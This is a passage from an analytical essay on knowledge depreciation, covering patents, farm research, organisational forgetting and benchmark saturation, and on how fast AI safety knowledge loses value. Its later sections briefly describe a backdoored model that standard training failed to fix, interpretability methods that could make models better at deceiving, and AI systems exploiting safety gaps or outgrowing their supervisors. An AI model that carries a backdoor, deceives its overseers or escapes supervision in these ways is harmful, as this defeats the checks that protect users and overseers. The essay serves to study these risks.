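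The patent studies avoid this problem because they divide citations by the number of patents available to cite. The reward-model figures lack this correction, as do those of Nguyen and Eger, who attribute the trend to faster production of new knowledge. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted fewer than 100 papers in 1987 and about 4,500 in 2024, growth of about 11 percent a year. The average reference list also grew, from about 11 entries to 61 in 2022. Together, these figures imply that NeurIPS papers now make roughly 250 times as many citations as in 1987, so an old paper can collect more citations than it used to even as its share of all citations falls sharply.

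Growth alone doesn't fully explain the reward-model figures. In the random-citation example, 43 percent of references would be less than two years old, compared with 62.2 percent in the actual papers. Reward-model researchers also cite enough old work to keep the average age at 3.6 years. This could mean that most results in the field date quickly and a few last, or that researchers cite the newest papers because reviewers expect it.

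*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) found that annual citations to papers that use AI in other sciences rise faster than those to other papers and fall faster after the peak. But the papers that use AI receive more citations per year at every age, and researchers still cite some of them after twenty years.

Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, came closer to measuring use. She tracked citations to 62 language models in 108,514 papers, and used another language model to separate papers that used the cited model in their research from those that only mentioned it. It classified 22,504 papers, about a fifth, as users. The classifier missed many sentences that reported use, so the true share is probably higher, but most citations to a language model are evidently a poor guide to whether anybody still uses it.

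Scientific use of models released in 2019 peaked after about 4.0 years, compared with about 1.5 years for models released in 2023. Across all the models, each later release year was associated with a 27 percent shorter time to the peak and a 23 percent shorter lifespan, which Trišović defines as the period when use stays above half its peak. The 23 percent compares the lifespans of models released in successive years, so it is not a depreciation rate. At that pace, a model released five years after another would have about 27 percent of the earlier model's lifespan.

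The most recent figures are the least reliable. The data stop at the end of 2025, so a model released in 2023 has only three yearly counts. Trišović fits a quadratic curve to each model, and such a curve can pass exactly through any three points. She also left out models whose use was still rising, which biases the sample of recent releases towards short-lived models. However, only five of the 62 models lacked a usable peak, and the trend remained when she required models to have a longer record. It seems safe to conclude that scientists are changing models more quickly. But a researcher who switches to a newer model may still use the same methods, so knowledge of those methods can stay useful after the older model is abandoned.

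*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 research records and found that the newest model named in each was typically about nine months old when the record appeared. In most cases, a newer version had already replaced at least one of the model families tested. Despite its title, the paper doesn't estimate a half-life. It warns that these findings don't show that performance decays at a predictable rate, since an old experiment may remain the best evidence about what it tested.

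There appears to be no published estimate of how fast citations to AI safety papers decline, whether measured in years or in the number of new papers published. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 693 papers on safety and reliability in generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and their citations, but did not measure how the citations aged. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that the number of safety papers had been rising since 2016. Few of these papers are old enough to show whether they will still be cited many years after publication, and the literature's rapid growth would make its references look young even if the older work had kept all its value.

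*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out a plan to examine at least 30 alignment papers, but for research standards such as stating limitations and testing the worst case, rather than for citation ageing. None of the papers in its pilot had independent verification. Even a good measure of citation ageing in this field would therefore be better evidence of which methods researchers still discuss than of which ones still make AI systems safer.

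## Evidence on public research and on forgetting inside organisations

Publicly funded US farm research, which anyone may use, has its greatest effect on productivity about 24 years after the spending. Some studies of shipyards and aircraft factories, however, find that a workforce forgets a large part of what it learned from experience within a year. Neither result depends on the profits of whoever paid for the knowledge, so imitation and lapsed patents do not count as losses.

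### Fifty years of farm research

*The Economic Returns to U.S. Public Agricultural Research* (Alston, Andersen and colleagues, 2010) compares farm productivity in 48 American states from 1949 to 2002 with public spending since 1890 on agricultural research and on extension, the advisory service that brings research results to farmers. Productivity here is output per unit of all inputs combined, so a gain counts even if competition passes it on to consumers as lower prices.

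They also allowed each state to benefit from research done elsewhere, especially in states that produced similar crops and livestock. A dairy state would gain more from another dairy state's research than from an orange-growing state's. On average, an extra dollar of research returned $21 to the state that spent it and $32 to the country as a whole, so a study of each state's own farms would miss about a third of the benefit.

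Research budgets change too slowly for anyone to estimate a separate effect for each of the previous 50 years. Alston and his co-authors therefore assumed a hump-shaped curve, the gamma distribution, and tried 64 versions of it. In the version that fitted best, the weight on spending from k years ago is proportional to:

(k + 1)^9 × 0.7^k

The first term grows as results mature and spread to more farms, and the second shrinks as those results fall out of use. The table compares this curve with one for research that loses 15 percent of its value a year from the start.

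| Years since the spending | Farm research, effect as a share of its peak | Constant 15 percent decay, share of initial effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 0 | 100 percent |
| 5 | 0.2 percent | 44 percent |
| 10 | 9 percent | 20 percent |
| 15 | 45 percent | 9 percent |
| 24 | 100 percent | 2 percent |
| 30 | 82 percent | 0.8 percent |
| 40 | 29 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 50 | 6 percent | Under 0.1 percent |

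If research loses value at a constant 15 percent a year, 80 percent of its total effect comes in the first ten years, compared with about half a percent on the curve for farm research. At that rate, research would have lost 98 percent of its value by the time farm research reaches its peak effect.

A lower rate would not solve the problem. At 3 percent a year, research would take 23 years to lose half its value, but its effect would still be greatest in the year of the spending. The rate of decline after the peak also rises instead of staying constant, from about 3 percent a year between years 24 and 30 to 10 percent over the next decade and 15 percent in the decade after that.

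The evidence for a lag of decades is stronger than the evidence for any of these exact numbers. The gamma formula itself produces the smooth hump and the accelerating decline, and the 50-year limit was an assumption. Alston and colleagues found the best-fitting versions nearly indistinguishable, although the year of the peak varied among them. They also had no long records of private or foreign research, so their estimates of the effects of public spending may include some effects of that other research.

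The timing of the peak also depends on the choice of equation. *Research Lags Revisited* (Alston, Pardey and Ruttan, 2008) reports that the peak moved from year 24 to year 13 when the model used the variables themselves instead of their logarithms. The logarithmic version fitted better, but the size of this shift suggests that 24 years is not a precise measurement.

Later work also favours long lags. *Agricultural R&D Lags from a Dual Perspective* found them when measuring productivity from prices and costs instead of quantities. Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025), in *R&D lags in economic models*, used long-run American farm data to test the lag patterns that economists apply to industrial research. They rejected those patterns and preferred a 50-year gamma curve. Alston and Pardey worked on both this study and the 2010 one, and both cover the same industry, so the agreement is weaker support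 than it looks.

### Why the peak comes so late

Crop breeding explains much of the delay. Breeders cross parent plants, grow the offspring in trials, select the best and multiply the seed, which takes five to ten years. Farmers then try the new variety on their own land, and its use may spread for another five to ten years. Alston, Pardey and Ruttan estimate that the benefits of a typical variety peak 15 to 25 years after the first spending and continue for at least another ten.

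Hybrid corn took longer. In 1918, Donald Jones, at a public research station in Connecticut, proposed a practical way to produce it. Iowa's farmers began planting it in the early 1930s, and hybrid corn's share of the American crop kept rising until about 40 years after the research began.

An old variety can also remain useful after farmers stop planting it, because breeders use it as a parent. The family tree of Pioneer 2375, a wheat released in 1989, has 133 documented entries, 31 of them from before 1920. Valuing those older varieties by their seed sales would make many of them appear worthless, even though farmers were still growing wheat that carried their genes.

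Some agricultural knowledge loses value quickly. Rust fungi, which attack wheat, mutate until they can infect varieties that used to resist them. Breeders must then find new resistance just to maintain yields, which agricultural economists call maintenance research. What breeders knew about resisting the old strain no longer protects the crop, even though it is still true and nobody has found a better way to resist that strain.

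Maintenance research is easy to overlook because its success leaves yields unchanged. American wheat yields rose by only 0.15 percent a year between 1866 and 1935, but the economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode argue that farmers and breeders were introducing new varieties throughout that period to cope with pests and diseases and to farm new regions. Judging that work requires comparing actual yields with what they would have been without it, which nobody observed.

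Alston, Pardey and Ruttan think industrial economists should use long, hump-shaped lags too, and call the usual model "fundamentally implausible" even for the most applied industrial research. They are right that research cannot have its greatest effect on the day a firm pays for it. But the American firms surveyed in 2010 reported that research took just under two years on average to begin contributing to profit, so the error is much smaller for business research than for plant breeding.

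How long research takes to have its main effect also seems to depend on who does it. The economist Jean-Paul Chavas and a colleague compared private and public farm research, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's agriculture college. The effect of private research peaked after five to ten years, while public research had its main effect after 15 to 25. Both kinds depend on the same seasons and the same farmers, so biology alone cannot explain the difference. Public laboratories probably do more of the basic work that others must develop further.

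Each of these lags combines the time knowledge takes to be produced, to spread and to fall out of use, so none of them is a depreciation rate. A modeller who needs to estimate a stock of public knowledge would do better to use the whole curve than the single rate that best approximates it.

### Learning curves that allow for forgetting

Workers usually need fewer hours to build each ship or aircraft as they build more of them. The ordinary learning curve assumes that they keep all this experience. To allow for forgetting, economists add a retention parameter, λ:

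hours per unit = A × E(t)^(−b)

E(t) = λ × E(t−1) + q(t)

E is the stock of experience, q is the number of units finished in the month, b measures how fast people learn, and A is a constant. The second equation is the perpetual inventory equation with ships in place of research spending. If λ is 0.95, 5 percent of the stock disappears every month. The loss over a year is 1 − λ^12, or 46 percent.

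*The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple, 1990) applied this model to the American yards that built Liberty ships, standard cargo vessels of the Second World War, and found very rapid forgetting. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, by kingcnut, quotes a summary by the physicist César Hidalgo that puts the monthly loss at 15 to 25 percent. At 25 percent, only 3 percent of a yard's experience would survive a year without production.

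In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard studied the cost of building Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a commercial aircraft. A model that included forgetting fitted the costs well, whereas the ordinary learning curve wrongly predicted that they would keep falling as the total number of aircraft grew. Benkard estimated that the firm lost about 4 percent of its experience a month, or 39 percent a year. Benkard also found that only some of the firm's experience carried over from one version of the aircraft to the next, so experience could lose value when the product changed as well as over time.

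The last column of the table below compares the hours a unit would take after a year's halt in production with the hours just before the halt. The figures are based on the assumption that each doubling of experience cuts the hours by 20 percent.

| Estimate | Monthly loss | Annual loss | Half-life | Hours per unit after a year's halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipyards, Argote and colleagues, upper figure | 25 percent | 97 percent | 2.4 months | 3.0 times as many |
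| Shipyards, Argote and colleagues, lower figure | 15 percent | 86 percent | 4.3 months | 1.9 times as many |
| Shipyards, Thompson, upper figure | 6 percent | 52 percent | 11 months | 1.3 times as many |
| Aircraft, Benkard | 4 percent | 39 percent | 17 months | 1.2 times as many |
| Shipyards, Thompson, lower figure | 3 percent | 31 percent | 23 months | 1.1 times as many |

Losing 39 percent of experience adds only about 17 percent to the hours in this example, because workers learn much more from the first few units than from later ones. A rate of forgetting is therefore a poor guide to lost performance unless one also knows the learning curve.

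### Why the same shipyards give different answers

The table's two figures for Thompson come from the same summary by Hidalgo, who adds that a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is correct at 6 percent a month, but at 3 percent it would take almost two years. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, concludes that the rate may well be zero.

Thompson built a new dataset from wartime records in the US National Archives, which made it possible to account for changes in what each yard was building. When a yard switches from Liberty ships to a different vessel, hours per ship rise while workers get used to the new design. If the data record only the number of ships, those extra hours show up in the model as forgetting.

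The shape of the learning curve can cause a similar error. If a yard finishes ten ships a month and forgets nothing, its experience grows from 60 ships after six months to 240 after two years. At the learning rate used above, hours per ship fall by 36 percent over those 18 months. If the yard instead loses 25 percent of its experience each month, its stock of experience can never exceed 40 ships. That stock reaches 33 ships after six months, so hours per ship fall by only 6 percent over the next 18 months.

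Hours may level off like this because the yard loses knowledge quickly or because it has run out of improvements to make. A halt in production would help to separate the two explanations, because only forgetting would leave workers slower when they returned. Thompson used the records to compare several forms of the learning curve, so the result depended less on any one of them.

Some of the productivity gains attributed to learning in the Liberty shipyards had other causes. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) found that adding new data on the yards' equipment changed estimates of how fast they learned, and that part of the rise in productivity came at the expense of quality. Thompson's 1997 working paper examined Calship, one of the largest yards, where output per worker rose as the yard added equipment and as its ships became more likely to develop fractures that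 endangered their crews. Since the model infers forgetting from departures from the learning curve, errors in the curve also distort the estimate of λ.

Research on aircraft costs raises the same doubt. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes work by Nickelsburg and Pilarski, who had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner as economists at its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. They asked whether costs rise when an assembly line slows down because workers forget or because of other disruptions, and found that forgetting had a smaller effect than earlier research had suggested.

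Thompson's evidence is the better guide to the shipyards because it removes errors that would look like forgetting. An annual loss of between zero and about 50 percent is plausible for this kind of production experience, but the 97 percent figure is not a sound basis for any model.

### People who leave and people who stay

A firm can lose knowledge because its workers' skills fade or because experienced workers leave. Factory studies usually can't separate these causes, since they record the firm's total output rather than who did the work. They count the experience of someone who left years ago the same as that of someone still on the job.

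David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, avoided this problem by studying ambulance crews. They used records of all trauma-related runs in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005, which identify the paramedics on each run. This let them use separate retention rates for the experience of people who stayed and people who left. They also allowed a new employee's recent experience to be worth less to the firm than a veteran's.

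Turnover and fading skills both mattered, but turnover had twice the effect. For example, suppose new and experienced employees learn equally from each run, and those who stay lose 5 percent of their experience in a given period. For turnover to matter twice as much, the firm would have to lose 15 percent of a departed employee's experience in the same period. Two firms with equally skilled people could therefore lose knowledge at very different rates if one kept its staff longer.

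Departures do less harm to a firm when technology is changing rapidly, because new equipment may soon make the departing employees' skills useless anyway. Adding a rate for forgetting to a rate for obsolescence would therefore count part of the same loss twice.

David and Brachet expect poor records to worsen both problems, because existing workers have nothing to refresh their memories and new ones can't look up what their predecessors knew. They also cite earlier research which found that people lose speed sooner than accuracy, and that skills fade most in tasks with a fixed sequence of steps. Production hours mainly measure speed, so factory rates may overstate how quickly people lose the ability to do a job correctly.

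### Learning from accidents

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit. They related the outcome of each launch to the organisation's earlier successes and failures, and allowed both kinds of experience to lose value over time. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures lasted longer.

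A likely reason is that a failed launch leads to an inquiry, a written report and changes to the rocket, whereas a successful one gives engineers little reason to examine what nearly went wrong. But the comparison may overstate how much organisations learn from failure, because an organisation with many failures has more room to improve, and one that keeps failing may stop launching and drop out of the data.

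NASA repeated some of the mistakes behind the 1986 *Challenger* disaster even though it had a full written account of them. A presidential commission explained that year how managers had come to accept damage to the space shuttle's rubber seals before a leaking seal destroyed *Challenger*. In 2003 *Columbia* broke up because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to accept that too. The board that investigated the second accident concluded that NASA had not corrected the institutional failures behind the first.

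People at NASA still knew why *Challenger* was lost. The report was available, and many of the staff had lived through the accident. But schedules and budgets had regained their influence over decisions, so the knowledge gave less protection than it had just after the inquiry. Estimating a retention parameter from accident rates would count this loss of protection as forgetting, although better archives would have done little to prevent it.

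Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler (2015) describe a similar pattern among drug companies in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*. A serious error turns a company's attention to safety, but if no other error follows, its attention gradually returns to developing new products. If safety lessons fade this way, the loss depends on how long a company has gone without an accident and how strong its competing goals are, and a constant annual rate would account for neither.

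### What written records preserve

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have not put into words, drawings or equations, and often can't. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designing a nuclear weapon depends on it. The paper draws on the history of weapons programmes and on interviews with American designers, who said that judgement was important and that newcomers learned it by working with experienced colleagues and seeing their designs tested.

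The history gives this argument some support. The Manhattan Project produced the first bomb in about three years. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the design from spies but took about four years after the war, and Britain took about five, although its team included several veterans of the American project. If documents were enough, one would expect the later programmes to have been much faster. However, the Soviet Union was also short of uranium, and Britain spent far less than the United States had, so we can't tell from the timing how much of the delay came from missing tacit knowledge.

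MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and the last designers retired without training successors, the world would have partly uninvented nuclear weapons. The physics and many of the drawings would survive, but a new generation would have to reinvent part of the craft. A ban on nuclear tests could have a similar but milder effect, because designers would no longer find out whether their judgement was correct. MacKenzie and Spinardi give no rate of loss, and the complete break in training they describe has not happened.

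A smaller break did happen in the production of Fogbank, a classified material used in the American W76 warhead. The US Government Accountability Office reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the government had lost the knowledge of how to make it. The factory had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, and almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. Engineers had to work out the process again, which delayed the warheads' refurbishment.

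Fuller records might not have been enough. According to *Fogbank* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2009), the engineers first followed the historical process but could not get the same result. The original raw material had contained an impurity that turned out to be essential, and modern purification removed it. The workers of the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded this or told their successors.

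## Whether AI safety knowledge ages like business research

Estimates of how fast research depreciates vary widely, largely because economists have measured different kinds of value. *Deflating Intangible Investment* (2021), a paper on adjusting research spending and similar investment for price changes, calls the results "very disparate". The table groups the estimates by what loses value.

| What loses value | Evidence | Loss per year |
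|---|---|---|
| The owner's revenue or profit | Profit model, ten American industries | 11 to 73 percent |
| | Patent renewals | 2 to 27 percent in most studies |
| | Australian inventors' reports | 2 to 7 percent |
| The firm's market value | Share prices of American manufacturers | 18 to 35 percent by period in Hall's final paper, 20 to 50 percent in an earlier draft |
| Usefulness to later inventors | Citations between American patents | 3 percent around 1900, 10 to 12 percent in 1990 |
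| Contribution to productivity | Output of manufacturers | −11 to 29 percent |
| | Output of American farms | No single rate, since the effect peaks after about 24 years |
| Skill gained from experience | Shipyards and an aircraft factory | 0 to about 50 percent |

In a hazard model, safety knowledge provides protection against a catastrophe, which none of these rates measures. Averaging them would not help, because Hall's minus 6 percent from output and 27.5 percent from share prices average about 11 percent, a rate that neither method supports. It is more useful to ask which causes of business depreciation would also make AI systems less safe.

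### Imitation and expired patents

When competitors copy a firm's research, the firm's profit falls, but the copying is beneficial if the research makes AI systems safer. Suppose three AI developers contribute equally to the hazard, and one finds a method that halves its own contribution. The total hazard falls by a sixth, or by half if the other two copy the method. Copying removes the first developer's competitive advantage, which might appear as depreciation in a study of share prices, but it triples the reduction in hazard.

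The expiry of a patent has a similar effect, because anyone may then use the method without paying. Rates based on profits, share prices or renewal fees therefore overstate how fast safety knowledge loses value, to the extent that they reflect competition. Nobody has worked out how much of these rates is due to competition. Li and Hall attribute changes in their rates over time to both technological change and levels of competition, but they don't separate the two.

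Copying a safety method can still increase the danger if the method also makes AI systems more capable, a possibility Gan considers in the paper on computing power. The method would then speed up development and raise the base hazard, but the knowledge would still give the same protection.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model competitive losses for AI models themselves. Four companies sell access to their models, and customers favour the most capable one. A model therefore loses commercial value when a rival releases a better one, even though the older model works exactly as before. The yearly depreciation rate is:

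δ = δ₀ + δ₁ × g + δ₂ × gap

Here δ₀ is the yearly depreciation from ageing hardware, set at 8 percent, g is the yearly growth of the best available technology, and the gap is how far a company has fallen behind the leader. With g at 10 percent and δ₁ at 1.5, a company with no gap faces depreciation of 23 percent a year. When Zhang and Zhang gave one company a large boost to its research, the depreciation rate for the other companies rose above 40 percent.

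These rates come from a simulation, and they are not consistent with the rest of the paper. Zhang and Zhang's formula for δ₁ gives about 2.9, which would make the basic rate 37 percent. They also report that a leader who stops doing research loses almost all of its 25 percent market share within three years. At a depreciation rate of 23 percent a year, it would still have about 12 percent.

Even reliable depreciation rates would measure only how fast research loses commercial value. A model does not become more dangerous when customers stop using it, and whatever made it safe continues to keep it safe.

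### Forgetting

Forgetting safety knowledge reduces protection, no matter who owns it. An AI developer may leave some of its safety work unpublished, and some of what its researchers know, such as how to recognise a suspicious test result, may be hard to write down. If the people who know these things leave, their colleagues may have to learn them again. Among Mississippi's ambulance crews, staff turnover did twice as much damage as fading skills.

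However, a researcher who moves to another AI developer takes much of this skill along, so the first developer loses it but the field keeps it if the new job uses it. Publishing a method also limits the loss. For illustration, if a developer had written down 80 percent of its safety knowledge and lost the rest at the aircraft factory's rate of 39 percent a year, it would lose about 8 percent of the total in the first year, compared with 39 percent if it had written down nothing. There appears to be no published estimate of how much safety knowledge is unpublished or how quickly developers lose it.

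Developers can also stop using what they know, as NASA did before the *Columbia* accident. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine what could make seven safety techniques fail. One possible cause is that developers are unwilling to accept the "safety tax", meaning whatever they must give up to make a system safe, which is often some performance. If a developer drops a technique because it makes its product worse, protection falls immediately, but the developer still has the knowledge and could restore the protection by using the technique again. A hazard model should treat this as a decision about which methods to use, because a depreciation rate would make the loss look gradual and hard to reverse.

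### Obsolescence, calendar decay and transfer loss

A better product reduces the value of what a firm knew about making the old one, but a better safety method does not reduce protection. Suppose developers replace a method that contributes 1.0 to the stock of safety knowledge, S, with one that contributes 1.2. Protection rises, and a modeller can record this by adding 0.2 to S, or by adding 1.2 and writing off 1.0, much as in Griliches's example of duplicated research. Adding 0.2 and also depreciating the old method would count the replacement twice.

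Protection does fall if AI systems change so much that an old method no longer works on them. Wheat rust, which mutates until it can infect resistant varieties, is a closer parallel here than most business research. But rust mutates whatever breeders do, whereas AI systems change because developers build new ones.

A model therefore needs to separate calendar decay, which is the value lost per year regardless of changes in AI capability, from transfer loss, which is the value lost per unit of capability gained, however long the gain takes.

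Suppose safety knowledge loses 15 percent of its value either each year (calendar decay) or with each new generation of AI models (transfer loss). Calendar decay leaves 85 percent after a year, however many generations developers produce. Transfer loss leaves 85 percent if they produce one generation that year, about 72 percent if they produce two, and the full value if they pause development.

Forgetting is mainly calendar decay, because people retire and change jobs even during a pause. Obsolescence is mainly transfer loss. Gan's main model includes neither kind of loss, so safety knowledge keeps its full value over time and when applied to stronger AI systems. One variant adds transfer loss but not calendar decay.

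It would be hard to tell from past data whether safety knowledge has a fixed loss per year or a fixed loss per unit of capability, because both fit equally well if capability rises at a steady pace. Researchers would need periods in which progress sped up or slowed down. Patent citations show that such a comparison can work, since Caballero and Jaffe's model fitted much better when they measured a patent's age by the number of later patents instead of by years.

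Measuring transfer loss also requires a scale for capability, and researchers have no standard one. Gan's scale runs from 0, for an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, for an AI that dominates top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Knowing that half the stock of knowledge is lost over that range would be little help in estimating how much is lost between two models released this year.

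### The case for a software or computing rate

A modeller who needs a number now could reasonably argue for using a software or computing rate. AI safety researchers work mostly with software, on systems that change quickly. *Deflating Intangible Investment* mentions the argument that the rate of obsolescence approximates the rate of technological progress. If that is right, knowledge about AI should become obsolete quickly. Li and Hall's main estimates are 30.8 percent a year for software and 36.3 percent for computers. Nobody has published a better-founded rate for safety knowledge, and leaving out depreciation means assuming a rate of zero.

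Depreciation rates for business research describe how long the research earns a profit. If a software company lost half its income to a rival, the profit model would attribute the loss to depreciation, even if every copy of the company's program still worked. Computer hardware has the same problem as a comparison, because newer machines push down an old machine's price even though it can still do as many calculations as before.

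Official depreciation rates for software have not always been based on much evidence. In describing its methods, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) said there had been "no subsequent studies of software depreciation" since the research behind its other rates. It therefore gave software the default treatment for assets without data, which relied on averages for other kinds of asset. Anyone who applied that rate to safety knowledge would have been relying partly on the depreciation of machinery.

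Rapid progress in AI is still a good reason to doubt that the rate is zero. Li and Hall link the fall in the software rate after the early 1990s to a more stable system for programmers. By the same reasoning, safety knowledge should last longer if AI systems change more slowly. This supports transfer loss over a fixed annual rate, because a loss of 30.8 percent every year would continue through a pause in development, when no new AI systems would make the old knowledge obsolete.

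### Tests that stop distinguishing models

Tests of AI models provide the clearest evidence of ageing. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. It saturates when the best models all score close to the highest score so far and the differences between them are too small to be meaningful.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks by comparing the best and fifth-best scores:

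saturation = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

For a test with 10,000 questions and a best score of 95 percent, saturation is 0.91 if the fifth-best score is 94 percent and 0.003 if it is 85 percent. Akhtar and colleagues rated saturation as high or very high (at least 0.7) in 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

That count depends heavily on how the study calculated the standard error. To keep very large tests from dominating the results, it used the square root of the number of questions, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as having 100. With the full number, saturation in the first example would be close to zero. When the study used the full number for all the benchmarks, only 18 percent stayed in the same category out of five, although their ranking changed little. The study is therefore better evidence of which tests are more saturated than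 of how many are saturated.

The data from Akhtar and colleagues also give little support for a fixed rate of ageing. Saturation was high in 42.9 percent of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5 percent of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. Age was among the more consistent predictors of high saturation when they considered many characteristics together. But the effects of age and model capability are hard to separate, because more generations of improving models have taken the older tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI evaluation, reasonably calls the trend suggestive rather than "evidence of a benchmark-aging law".

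The sample may also make old tests look more durable than they are. Akhtar and colleagues mostly chose benchmarks that developers still used and that had recent scores available, so tests that quickly became useless may be missing. This could partly explain why nearly half of the oldest benchmarks had not reached high saturation, even though *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a benchmark's life cycle as now "compressed to months".

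*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains how benchmarks lose value. As models improve, they all begin to answer the easiest questions correctly, then harder ones, so fewer and fewer questions distinguish between them. This is transfer loss, because the same test would remain just as informative if models stopped improving.

Most of these benchmarks measure general ability, not safety, but the same problem affects tests that developers use to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Failing a test of planning cyberattacks is some evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. Once every new model passes, a pass is still a warning, but it can't show how much more dangerous the latest model is than the one before.

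A saturated test may still be useful if researchers keep records of how models solved the questions as well as their scores. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that these records contain information about models' ability even when all the answers are correct.

Knowledge of how to write good tests may last longer than the tests. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, although the groups also differed in other ways. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy does not help.

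### Training methods, interpretability and theory

For other kinds of safety knowledge, the evidence shows at most the direction of change, not its rate. Some training methods have stayed in use for years. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and developers train the original model to score well. Writing in 2025, Dung and Mai call the method a default part of many language models and cite a 2017 paper as an early source for it. Depreciation of 15 percent a year would have left the method with 27 percent of its original value after those eight years, and Li and Hall's software rate would have left it with 5 percent.

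But developers may keep using a method after it has stopped giving much protection. Training with human feedback, for example, also makes models more helpful and less likely to insult customers, so developers have commercial reasons to use it. Its value for safety depends on people being able to recognise good answers, which becomes harder as models surpass them. Dung and Mai also cite an experiment in which human feedback and other standard training failed to remove a backdoor that made a model misbehave whenever its instructions contained a particular trigger.

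The findings of interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, may become obsolete faster than its methods. In representation engineering, researchers give a model examples of a concept such as honesty and look for a matching pattern in its internal activity. They can then change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening that pattern. The next model may not have the same pattern, so researchers may have to search again, but they can use the same procedure. Dung and Mai expect the procedure to work on models of any capability, though they warn that using it to train a model could make the model better at deceiving people.

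They also describe sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate concepts. The autoencoders could give researchers more precise control, but they are hard to scale and evaluate. If researchers discover that a method like this never measured what they thought it did, they should lower their estimate of its original value. Treating the correction as depreciation would imply that the method once protected people and then stopped.

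Theory ages differently again, because a proof stays true but its assumptions may stop fitting the systems people build. In AI debate, for example, two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges which is right. Researchers proposed the idea in 2018, and by 2023 they had proved that honest arguments can win under idealised conditions, even against a much stronger opponent. But Dung and Mai doubt that people could always follow a debate between superintelligent systems, just as gorillas could not judge a debate between humans.

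In 2025, Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general system that used debate, a safety technique proposed seven years earlier. Debate had therefore provided little direct protection by then. Under the standard depreciation formula, research never gains value after the year of the spending, so the formula would misrepresent debate even at a depreciation rate of zero.

### Safety debt

Safety can fall behind without any loss of knowledge. Wallich and Douglas (2026), in *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, define safety debt as the cost of closing the gaps between how developers make an AI system safe and how they need to. They argue that this debt is growing quickly because developers often choose safety measures that don't scale to more advanced and less transparent models. The term comes from technical debt, the future work that software engineers create by taking shortcuts.

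Wallich and Douglas think safety debt is harder to manage because AI capabilities and uses change unpredictably, and closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem. They add that most of the harm falls on people other than the developer, who therefore has less reason to act, and that attackers or AI systems themselves may exploit the gaps.

Part of this debt is transfer loss, since a safety measure that works on today's models may fail on stronger ones. The rest comes from models becoming more dangerous, which raises the base hazard even if the measures work as well as before. A modeller who already includes that rise should not count it again as depreciation. Wallich and Douglas make a policy argument without measuring the debt, so their work can't show how much comes from each source.

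### Sudden loss at a capability threshold

Researchers usually model calendar decay and transfer loss as gradual, but a safety method may work well up to some level of capability and then fail. For example, human feedback may give good results until models produce work that people cannot judge. Data from weaker models would show little or no loss, so a depreciation rate estimated from that data would be far too low.

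Dung and Mai think most of the seven techniques could fail if AI systems become extremely capable or their capabilities jump suddenly. In their discussion, only representation engineering and iterated amplification clearly avoid this problem. Iterated amplification trains an AI system by having a person break hard tasks into easier ones for weaker systems.

A method can also fail because progress comes in large jumps. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI model, which can then help train the next one. If the next model is much more capable, the older one may be unable to supervise it. The same total gain in smaller steps might not have caused a failure, so transfer loss may depend on the size of each step as well as the total change in capability.

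The danger is greater if several methods fail together. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each have a one in ten chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the techniques always fail under the same conditions.

How AI safety knowledge loses value also depends on whether methods fail together. Suppose five methods each halve the hazard, so together they divide it by 32. If they stop working at different levels of capability, the hazard doubles each time one fails, and a gradual rate of transfer loss may be a tolerable approximation. If they all stop working at the same level, there is no loss for a long period and then the hazard becomes 32 times as high, which no constant rate can represent.

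Dung and Mai find that the techniques with the lowest costs, including human feedback and weak-to-strong generalization, share almost all the weaknesses considered in their analysis. These techniques also fit most easily into current training. The analysis is theoretical and exploratory, and covers only some of the available techniques. It gives a reason to worry that safety knowledge could lose its value suddenly, but no way to tell at what level of AI capability that would happen.

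### Knowledge that becomes more useful

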